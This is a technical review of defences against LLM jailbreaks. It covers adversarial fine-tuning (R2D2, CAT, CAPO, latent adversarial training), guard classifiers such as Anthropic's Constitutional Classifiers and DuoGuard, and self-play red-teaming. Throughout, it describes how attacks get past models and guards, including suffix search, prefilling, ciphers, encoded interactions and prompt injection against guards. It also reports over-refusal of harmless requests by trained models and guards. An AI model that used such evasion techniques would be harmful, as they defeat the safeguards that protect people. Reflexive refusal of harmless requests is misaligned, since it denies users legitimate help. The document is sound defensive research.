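Because tokens are discrete, a gradient can only indicate which swaps might help, and the algorithm has to run the model on each candidate to check. R2D2 takes five GCG steps at a time and tests 512 candidates at each step, so updating one suffix needs 2,570 passes through the model. Xhonneux and colleagues count 165.6 million passes in a full R2D2 run, more than 99% of them used to compute attacks.

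Mazeika and colleagues reported the best resistance to GCG at the time, but *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that over-refusal can account for such a result. The paper tested Mistral 7B at several points during R2D2 training, using GCG attacks prepared in advance and XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. After 50 and 100 training steps, none of the attacks succeeded, but the model also refused every XSTest prompt. By step 500, it refused only 22.8% of them, and the attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time. A copy with ordinary fine-tuning refused 7.6% of the safe prompts and had an ASR of 57.8%, so R2D2 had more than halved the ASR but tripled over-refusal.

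Even that improvement depended on using attacks prepared in advance. When Lan and colleagues ran new GCG attacks against the R2D2 model, the ASR was 41.5% at step 250 and 61.3% at step 500, compared with 3.5% and 25.0% for the prepared attacks. At step 50 the model resisted the new attacks too, but by refusing harmless requests as well. The experiment used one model and one random seed, and its last test came at step 500, whereas the original run had 2,000 steps. It is therefore weak evidence about the R2D2 model that Mazeika and colleagues released, but it shows that a zero ASR during adversarial training may mean only that the model refuses everything.

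### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues kept most of R2D2's loss and replaced the search. Their attack adds a small vector *δ* to the embedding of each token in the request. The inner step repeats this update ten times:

$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\delta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_{\delta}\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big).$$

The gradient shows how to change every number in the embeddings to make the harmful reply *ŷ* more likely, and *α* sets the step size. Each token's vector must stay within a length *ε*, which the researchers set as a fraction of the average embedding's length. This limit is essential because when they removed it, the attack defeated every model they tested, including the adversarially trained ones.

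The outer step has two versions. One of them, CAT, uses the same three terms as R2D2 but corrects the away term. A log-probability has no lower bound, so training can always lower the loss by making the harmful reply less likely. In early trials this term dominated, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. CAT therefore almost ignores the toward and away terms once they pass a threshold.

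CAPO does without ordinary conversations and stays close to the original model instead. Its loss is

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^{2},\qquad h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)},$$

where *θ*₀ stands for the original parameters. The quantity *h* measures how much the trained model under attack favours the refusal over the harmful reply, compared with the original model under no attack. With *β* = 0.25, the loss is lowest at *h* = 2, when the odds of refusal are e², or about 7.4, times the original odds. Because the loss rises again beyond that point, the model gains nothing by becoming ever more averse to the harmful reply.

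Each inner step needs one forward pass to compute the reply's probability and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Ten steps take 20 passes, with no candidates to test.

| Method | Passes per attack | Passes in the whole run | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 2,570 | 165,632,000 | 1,567.8 seconds |
| CAT | 20 | 234,000 | 3.2 seconds |
| CAPO | 20 | 552,960 | 3.2 seconds |

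Xhonneux and colleagues report a 299-fold reduction in computation, based on comparing R2D2's total with CAPO's. R2D2's total is about 708 times CAT's. Each R2D2 step takes 490 times as long but handles four times as many examples, so the time per example differs by a factor of about 120.

They tested the trained models on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, using GCG and two other attacks that produce real text. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR uses another language model to revise its request after each reply. The table gives percentages before and after training. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. R2D2 has no "before" figures because Mazeika and colleagues started from a base model with no chat training.

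| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MMLU score | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 38.9 → 38.3 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70 → 17.5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 12.5 | 38.9 → 37.5 | 100 → 100 |
| Phi-3 Mini, CAT | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 69.4 → 67.3 | 97.5 → 65 |
| Phi-3 Mini, CAPO | 25 → 0 | 12.5 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 69.4 → 67.2 | 97.5 → 90 |
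| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 54.3 → 50.7 | 100 → 100 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 | 60.3 → 56.7 | 100 → 99 |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 43.2 → 43.0 | 97.5 → 95 |
| Mistral 7B base, R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 61.7 | 42.5 |

The embedding attacks greatly reduced the success of GCG on every model, but their effect on PAIR was uneven. CAT left PAIR's success rate unchanged on Phi-3 Mini and only slightly lower on Mistral, which suggests that it protects better against strange suffixes than against requests in natural language. The sample is also small. With 40 requests, a measured ASR of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 7%. (For R2D2 under PAIR, the paper's table has 60% and its text 40%.)

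The models were probably less capable than their capability scores suggest. MMLU scores fell by less than four points, but on MT-Bench, which rates the quality of chat replies, Zephyr dropped from 7.28 to 5.51 out of 10 and Gemma from 5.76 to 4.64. Xhonneux and colleagues also gave the models 5,700 MMLU questions in their normal chat format. R2D2 refused 308, which they present as a fault of that method, but Zephyr trained with CAT refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none.

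Tone could also affect whether R2D2's model refused a request. The model refused both harmful and harmless requests phrased as commands, and answered both when the user asked politely. The HarmBench requests it was trained on are mostly commands, so it had learned to recognise their phrasing as well as their harm.

### Perturbing the activations

The text that triggers a given failure may be very hard to find because there are so many possible prompts, but the same failure may correspond to a fairly simple change in the model's activations. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed training models to withstand adversarial changes to a hidden layer's activations, in the hope of fixing failures that nobody had found an input for.

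If *g* stands for the layers after the attack and *h* for the activations that the earlier layers compute from *x*, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(h(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

This version is untargeted, because the attack's only objective is to raise the loss on the desired output *y*. Projected gradient descent finds *δ*, as it does for images.

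Casper and colleagues got their strongest results in image classification, where they tested networks on 18 kinds of attack that they had kept out of training. Latent training gave a better trade-off between accuracy on normal images and accuracy under these attacks than training on altered images did. Training on altered images sometimes made a network less robust to the new attacks. In a text-classification task, the advantage of latent training was only about 1%, measured by the area under the trade-off curve. They also trained Llama 2 7B to forget harmful text and triggers planted in the model, but didn't test it on jailbreaks. With some settings the training strengthened the triggers, and results depended heavily on which layer they attacked.

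Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied the idea to jailbreaks using a targeted attack. The inner step perturbs the model's activations to make a specific harmful reply likely. The perturbations apply only at the positions of the user's prompt, in four evenly spaced layers, with a separate limit for each layer. The outer step trains the model to make a refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. To preserve helpfulness in Llama 2, the researchers alternated this with training on ordinary conversations. For Llama 3, they instead penalised the KL divergence between the original and trained models' predictions on harmless text, which generally worked better.

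On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of GCG fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and that of PAIR from 8.9% to 3.3%. Prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer, fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Much of the improvement against GCG and prefilling came from ordinary refusal training. Training on the same harmful requests and refusals without any attack reduced GCG's success rate to 3.9% and prefilling's to 13.5%, though PAIR's rose to 14.3%. The full method attacked the embeddings as well as the activations, so its results don't isolate the contribution of the hidden layers. In a separate comparison, training against untargeted attacks protected the model about as well as training against targeted ones for some jailbreaks, but much less well for others.

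Sheshadri and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B with R2D2, and found that their own method did at least as well on all but one measure. R2D2 required 6,558 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while their method required 9 times as many. R2D2 therefore used more than 700 times as many passes as their method, but only about 36 times as many GPU hours. Counts of passes don't reflect that a GPU can test many candidate suffixes at once, so the difference in a developer's bill is probably closer to 36-fold. That is still large enough to affect whether a developer can afford to train on worst-case inputs at all.

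### Reducing over-refusal

Sheshadri and colleagues reported very little over-refusal. Their Llama 3 model answered 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones. Later researchers tested models trained with the same method on OR-Bench, a harder set of harmless requests that are close to the boundary of what a model should refuse. The original Llama 3 8B refuses about 10% of them. After targeted latent training, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) found that it refused 44.6%, in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that it refused 38.4%, in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*. Both teams were promoting rival methods, but their figures were similar, so the original test was probably too easy.

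Yi and colleagues propose that models start to refuse borderline harmless requests after adversarial training because the activations for those requests shift. They initially lie near the activations for plainly harmless requests, and training moves them part of the way towards those for harmful ones.

The LATPC method has a training stage and a correction that runs when people use the model. The training stage builds on refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. ReFAT takes the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests, which approximates a feature that makes the model refuse. Without searching for an attack, it removes that feature while training the model to refuse anyway. LATPC removes only the components of the difference that vary least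 between pairs of requests, on the reasoning that these are the most reliable signs of harm.

For the correction, Yi and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell borderline requests from plainly harmless ones. If the classifier labels a request borderline, the program moves the request's activations just far enough towards the harmless side to change the label.

The correction cut over-refusal from 83.1% to 45.0% on Mistral 7B and from 48.5% to 33.1% on Gemma 7B, but both rates were still much higher than the 22.5% and 13.1% measured before any adversarial training. On Llama 3 8B the rate fell from 52.3%, but two tables in the paper disagree on whether it fell to 26.2% or 36.2%. The higher figure seems more likely, since the paper gives the reduction as 16.1 points. In that case LATPC refused more harmless requests than ReFAT, which refused 29.2%, and the paper's claim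 that LATPC has the best balance among the adversarial methods on that model is much weaker.

Correcting over-refusal by moving activations towards the harmless side can also change how often attacks succeed. On Mistral, it raised the success rate of the strongest attack from 10.7% to 26.4%, as might be expected, but on Llama 3 it lowered the same attack's success rate from 67.9% to 13.8%. A developer would therefore have to measure both over-refusal and attack success again on each model.

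### Attacks without a fixed target

Chen and colleagues traced the remaining weakness to the attacks used in training. Targeted latent training pushes the model towards a fixed harmful reply, usually a direct answer to the request. A real jailbreak may get the same harmful content as a line in a play, as a string in a computer program, or in another language. If training covers only direct compliance, the defender is not trained to refuse in those other situations. Latent attacks therefore need variety too, even though they are not written as text.

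Their inner step removes the target and finds 64 different attacks at once:

1. The program starts with 64 random directions and adds each of them to the activations at layer 10, for a small batch of harmful requests.
2. It measures how far each direction moves the activations at layer 20, where the model is closer to deciding how to respond, and averages the movement over the requests.
3. It puts the 64 average movements into the columns of a matrix *C* and adjusts the directions to maximise the nuclear norm of *C*, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values.

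The nuclear norm grows when the movements are large and when they point in different directions. For two movements of length 1, it is √2 (about 1.41) if they are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular. An attack therefore adds more to the norm when it has a large effect that no other attack already has. Its average effect is large only if the direction affects different requests in a similar way.

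This objective has no term for harm, so the program could in theory find large changes that have nothing to do with safety. To check, Chen and colleagues examined the model's replies during one search. The share of harmful replies rose from 17% at the start to around 70% after a few steps. The replies also fell into more distinct groups, including role-play, code and other languages.

The outer step trains the model to refuse harmful requests under all the directions. For harmless requests, it penalises the KL divergence from the original model's answers, also under attack. The table shows the results for three models. The harmfulness score, from 0 to 100, is this report's average of the paper's separate figures for seven jailbreak methods. It measures how useful the harmful answers were, so it is not an ASR.

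| Model | Harmfulness: original | Harmfulness: targeted | Harmfulness: target-free | Over-refusal: original | Over-refusal: targeted | Over-refusal: target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 5.6% | 21.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 10.0% | 38.4% | 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.8 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 4.2% |

Removing the target reduced both harmfulness and over-refusal compared with the targeted method. Over-refusal was still about 2 to 3.5 times that of the original models, even though the models had trained on requests similar to those in the over-refusal test. The training data included 1,000 harmless requests from OR-Bench, which also supplied the test. Average scores on three standard tests of general ability fell by only 0.8 to 2.6 points.

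The new method is also faster than the targeted method, taking 0.012 seconds per attack instead of 0.85, because it computes all 64 attacks together. But its inner step needs about 64 times as much memory for activations.

Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to variety, and an experiment on Qwen2.5 partly supports them. They compared training with no attack, with one targeted direction, with 512 directions, and with the 64 most dissimilar of those 512. The 64 dissimilar directions protected the model as well as all 512 did, and both sets did better than the single direction. But they didn't try 64 similar directions, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from variety and how much from using more than one direction.

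### Whether small perturbations cover real attacks

The continuous methods all train the defender against small changes to the embeddings of the original request, but people who write jailbreaks can make much larger changes. A request rewritten as a scene from a play has embeddings far from those of the original, so neither resisting every small shift nor resisting every suffix guarantees that the defender will resist it.

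Attacking a hidden layer narrows this gap, because the play and the plain request may produce similar activations in layers that represent what the user wants. Without a limit on size, such an attack could imitate the effect of any prompt of the same length. But unlimited attacks always succeed, so training has to limit their size, which excludes some states that real prompts can produce. The remaining attacks can also produce many states that no prompt can. Learning to resist these states may use up training and make the model more cautious than it needs to be.

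None of the continuous methods trains on adversarial text, yet the trained models resist text attacks much better. Xhonneux and colleagues checked that the embedding attacks caused this improvement by running CAPO's training without them. On Gemma, GCG's success rate then fell by only 2.5 points, compared with 52.5 points when the training included attacks. Even a single gradient step per attack, which takes 2 passes instead of 20, reduced the success rate by 62.5 points. So for GCG, the defender learns something from the embedding attacks that carries over to real tokens.

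They also report a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that they computed this from only four models, all versions of Gemma trained with different settings. The result shows that the embedding attack can help a developer choose settings for one model, but it gives little evidence about other models or about attacks that rewrite the request.

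Yu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect transfer. They claim that many kinds of jailbreak work by removing the refusal feature from the model's activations. If so, a developer could defend against all of them by training the model to refuse without that feature. Yi and colleagues' images of activations fit this account, since five kinds of jailbreak all moved harmful requests towards harmless ones.

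Other results count against it. Yi and colleagues tested their defences with a published attack that combines a prompt template with a random search for tokens. On HarmBench requests, it succeeded 91.8% of the time against the original Llama 3 8B and 88.1% after ReFAT training, so training the model to resist losing the refusal feature barely helped. LATPC reduced the rate to 13.8%, and targeted latent training reduced it to 12.9%. Most of this apparent protection disappeared on AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, where the attack succeeded 63% of the time against the same LATPC model and 67% after targeted latent training. On Qwen2 7B, LATPC hardly helped even on HarmBench, where it lowered the attack's success rate from 88.7% to 79.2%.

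The gap is clearest for CodeChameleon, which disguises a request as an encoded programming task. Its harmfulness score started between 22 and 26 on Chen and colleagues' three models, and targeted latent training lowered it by only about three points on each. The same training lowered GCG's score by 25 to 54 points. The target-free method brought CodeChameleon's score down to between 6 and 9. These results are good evidence for both sides of the argument, because a narrow set of perturbations misses a whole style of attack, while a broader set covers much of it, still without adversarial text.

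It is uncertain how much further this can go. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method explores only straight-line changes close to the model's normal activations, whereas real jailbreaks probably don't lie along straight lines. Sheshadri and colleagues found through manual testing that people could still jailbreak their Llama 3 model, although it took more effort. The language models these researchers trained all had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results don't show how well the methods work on the largest models. The case for low-compute worst-case training is strong for suffix attacks on small models. For attacks that rewrite the request, it depends on how well the perturbations match what people write, which a developer can find out only by attacking the finished model with text.

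## The case for a separate guard model

Training the defender to withstand attacks changes the model that everybody uses, so each round of training may make it refuse more harmless requests or answer less well. A separate guard model screens the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it scores as harmful. When someone finds a new attack, the developer can retrain the guard on examples of it without changing the main model. The guard also makes attacks harder, because the same input has to get past the guard and still make the main model misbehave.

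Anthropic turned to guards partly because fine-tuning models on successful attacks had disappointed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the resulting resistance did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code. Rather than try to stop every jailbreak, the researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on nearly every question in a dangerous field, because a novice who wants to make a chemical weapon needs detailed, correct answers to many questions.

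### Training from a written constitution

The system that Anthropic announced in February 2025 has one guard for the user's input and another for the main model's output. Both learn from synthetic data, which the researchers produce as follows:

1. They write a constitution, a list in plain language of allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden.
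2. A language model with no training to refuse writes requests in every category, then answers them.
3. Programs transform these texts by translating them, paraphrasing them, recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, or combining several such changes.
4. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks. The researchers only prompt this attacker and do not train it.
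5. The researchers add harmless text from contractors and fine-tune the guards to separate harmful from harmless.

To cover a new danger, they can add a category to the constitution, generate new data and retrain.

The transformations and the prompted attacker replace the inner maximum in the min-max objective, but neither searches for the inputs on which the current guard does worst. The guard's resistance to other attacks therefore depends on generalisation, and only testing can measure that resistance.

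The output guard scores the answer after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through. But the training labels apply to whole answers, and a harmful answer may open with harmless sentences. Sharma and colleagues first train the guard to predict the final label from each partial answer. They then gradually switch to using the highest score so far, because the system can't take back text the user has already seen.

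### Thousands of hours of attacks

For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate is partly based on self-reported hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six.

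The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. That rate is too high for a commercial product, so the test is weak evidence about guards that companies could use.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts to measure how much each layer contributed. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against the normal model. Adding the input guard reduced this to 2%, and adding the output guard reduced it to 0.5%. The attacker had to get past both the guard and the main model, but the main model's refusals stopped very little. The starting rate was low, probably because attackers had reworded many questions until they meant something else.

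A later version used smaller guards, a longer list of allowed content and a constitution limited to chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks, including kinds left out of training, from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post announcing the system, describes that increase as not statistically significant. The small increase depends on the constitution's narrow subject. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

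From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The company counted 339 participants who got past at least one question and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic considered borderline. HackerOne, which helped run the challenge, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the other two used several individual jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

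The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a novice could not judge. Anthropic also left the guards unchanged all week, although being able to retrain them quickly is a large part of the case for having them. The result is a fair measure of how long an unchanged guard lasts against a motivated crowd, but it doesn't show how well a guard would hold up if its developer kept updating it.

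Government testers had more information than the public. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), including tests on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic gave the testers unguarded versions of the models, documents on the system's design, and the guards' live scores. The testers found prompt injections that worked on the guard itself, requests disguised with ciphers, and harmful text split into harmless-looking pieces. They also developed a universal jailbreak that hid the whole interaction by encoding it. Anthropic restructured the system in response, because patching only that jailbreak would have left the system open to similar attacks.

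### Reading the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor to the earlier system, and traces that system's weakness to judging inputs and outputs separately. For example, if a user and the model agree that "punctual" will mean "lazy", and the model then calls a named colleague punctual, the insult passes as a compliment because the output guard's input doesn't include the agreement.

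Such disguises make the main model less capable. One attack of this kind reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. An attacker who gets past the guard may therefore receive poor answers. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

The researchers replaced the separate guards with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer in the context of the question. It took 50% more compute to run, so they added a first guard that uses less compute to screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones to the classifier. The first guard doesn't refuse anything itself, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

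In the final version, the first guard is a linear probe, which adds little computation because it only takes a weighted sum of activations that the main model has already produced. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second guard, and the system then combines both scores. A probe and a separate classifier make the same mistakes less often than two separate classifiers do, so combining them catches more attacks.

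Like the earlier output guard, the probe has to judge unfinished answers using labels for whole exchanges. Its training loss is

$$\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}.$$

Here *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and *z̄*ₜ is the probe's average score over the 16 tokens up to position *t*. The function *σ* turns that score into a probability, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) penalises probabilities far from *y*. With *τ* = 1, a position that scores 3 has about 400 times the weight of one that scores −3. The probe can therefore score a harmless opening as harmless even if the answer later becomes harmful. If the probe confidently flags a position in a harmless exchange, that position gets most of the weight, so training strongly discourages such false alarms.

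The table compares four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
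| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The company also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from the small 2025 sample. Compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues give for the older design, the drop is only about a third.

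The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. If the oldest design's rate still applied, 198,000 attempts would be expected to turn up about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and bounties also changed between tests. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme used automated tools and much effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design that lacked the probe. When the paper appeared, nobody had found one for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks.

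The probe also makes the guard less separate from the main model because it reads that model's activations. A developer who changes the main model has to train a new probe, although that takes little computation.

### How fast a guard can change

A case in June 2026 tested the argument about retraining. Researchers at Amazon had reported a jailbreak that got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, once, to supply an exploit. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide. The government lifted the controls 19 days later (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*), and Anthropic restored access with a retrained guard. Anthropic says the new guard blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

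This is good evidence that a developer can fix a known vulnerability in weeks, but it doesn't show whether the guard would stop the next technique. Anthropic also acknowledged that the new guard flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Some of this over-refusal is deliberate. Anthropic sets what it calls a safety margin, which blocks many benign requests so that only clearly safe ones get through.

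The margin can be very wide. In the week of Fable 5's launch, the question "What is protein?" made the system switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Retraining can correct this kind of error too. Anthropic later spent several weeks rewriting the guard's biology rules with expert advice, and retrained the guard to allow more benign requests.

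### Training a guard against a generator

Anthropic's published method uses an attacker that does not learn from the guard. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, train the two against each other. Their guard, DuoGuard, has half a billion parameters and starts from about two million labelled examples of safe and unsafe text, 81% of them in English. Each round has four steps:

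1. A generator, an 8-billion-parameter model without safety training, rewrites each example eight times in a chosen language. The new versions are supposed to keep the original label.
2. The guard classifies them.
3. The researchers add the versions it got wrong to the training data and retrain the guard from scratch.
4. They train the generator to prefer versions that the guard got wrong to versions that it got right.

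The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where *θ* and *φ* are the parameters of the guard and the generator, *x̃* is a rewritten text and *y* its label. The first term is large when the guard gives the correct label a low probability. The second keeps the generator close to its starting point. Since the generator also rewrites safe examples, it finds harmless text that the guard wrongly flags as well as harmful text that it misses, so the same training works against over-refusal.

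Deng and colleagues prove that, for a suitable *β*, the two players converge to a Nash equilibrium, at which neither can do better by changing alone. The proof assumes each player can adopt any probability distribution, which real networks can't. The objective also rewards the generator for turning a harmful text into a harmless one if the guard correctly calls it safe, and the guard then trains on a wrong label. The researchers use separate prompts for safe and unsafe examples and filter the data, which should reduce the problem.

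The DuoGuard paper compared DuoGuard with Meta's much larger LlamaGuard3 8B using F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a guard misses harmful text or flags harmless text.

| English benchmark | DuoGuard 0.5B | LlamaGuard3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 |
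| Average | 74.9 | 63.4 |

RTP-LX alone accounts for over 60% of the difference in the averages. DuoGuard does worse on XSTest, which is designed to expose over-refusal. It takes 16.5 milliseconds per input and LlamaGuard3 takes 58.9, so DuoGuard is about 3.6 times as fast, although the abstract gives a speed-up of 4.5 times.

Training against the generator seems to have helped most where real data were scarce. Deng and colleagues saw large gains after the first round in Spanish and German, which made up only about a tenth of the original examples. The lead in English may come more from the original data. All these tests used fixed benchmarks, and nobody trained a new generator against the finished guard. DuoGuard's results therefore support using this kind of training to make a small, accurate multilingual classifier, but they do not show that the classifier resists an attacker who adapts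 to it.

### What a guard can miss

A guard is also a model that reads the attacker's text, so it can be attacked too, as the government testers showed with prompt injections. Sharma and colleagues found that larger guards and more training data improved robustness, but a larger guard costs more to run on every request. Automated attacks have also become stronger. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its own automated attack system had matched or beaten the best human submissions against three generations of its biological-weapons guards.

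The exchange classifier only partly resolves the objection about context. Its input is a single conversation, so it can't identify who is asking or detect a project spread over several accounts. In some of the best attacks on the 2025 prototype, the attacker reworded a forbidden question as an innocent one, and even a person reading the whole conversation might be unsure how to judge such a request.

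One response is to add a later check by a more capable model. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess the whole conversation after each of its answers. With Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. That rate is 20 times the share of traffic that the 2026 guard refuses, so refusing every flagged conversation would block many harmless ones, but the assessments also rank conversations for human review. The method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. However, the attacker has just been talking to the same model that makes the assessment, so it may fail to flag the conversations in which the attack succeeded.

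A guard also covers only the subjects in its constitution, and it works only where the developer controls access. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the guard, leaving the main model's training as the only defence.

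## The case for training both in one game

How well a model resists jailbreaks without a guard depends on the attacks it was trained against. Developers can alternate between training an attacker and the defender, as in *Active Attacks*. But each is held fixed while the other trains, so the attacker adapts to one version of the defender, and the defender may learn to refuse one set of attacks and little else.

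When the attacker and defender train together, each has to adapt as the other changes. If the attacker finds that asking for a scene from a play produces an insult about a named colleague, the defender starts learning to refuse such requests in the same training step. The trick soon stops earning reward, which pushes the attacker to try others. Advocates expect this to keep the attacks varied and to make the defender resist a wider range of attacks than training on a fixed collection would.

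In *MART* (2023), an early version of the idea, the attacker and defender still take turns. In each round the attacker writes new prompts for the latest defender, which then learns safe answers to them through fine-tuning. After several rounds, the rate of unsafe answers had fallen by 84.7% according to a reward model but by only 53.7% according to human evaluators. The gap suggests that a defender can learn to get high scores from a reward model without becoming equally safe. Simultaneous training carries the same risk. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) treats a conversation between attacker and defender as a game of several moves, and argues that a changing defence should push attackers towards varied and less predictable attacks.

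In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, a method that updates both attacker and defender in every training step instead of training them in rounds. They also proved a theorem about where such training would lead if it ran to its end.

### Zero-sum games and equilibrium

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Write *r*(*y*_A, *y*_D) for the defender's reward when it gives reply *y*_D to prompt *y*_A. The attacker's reward is then −*r*. A policy *π* is a player's rule for choosing moves, possibly at random, and *V*(*π*_A, *π*_D) is the defender's average reward when the players use those policies. A pair of policies, marked with stars, is a Nash equilibrium if

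$$V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D)\;\le\;V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)\;\le\;V(\pi_A,\pi_D^*)\qquad\text{for all }\pi_A,\pi_D.$$

The left-hand inequality means that the defender can't raise its reward by changing only its own policy, and the right-hand inequality means that the attacker can't lower the defender's reward by changing only the attacker's policy. The right-hand inequality is the attractive one for safety because it covers every attack the attacker could write.

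An equilibrium can still be a poor outcome. Suppose the attacker sends only harmful requests, and the defender loses 1 whenever it answers one. Always refusing is then an optimal policy because it loses nothing, and the defender has no reason to be useful. Now suppose the attacker can also send harmless requests, and the defender loses 1 whenever it refuses one. The table gives the defender's loss.

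| | Defender answers | Defender refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless request | 0 | 1 |

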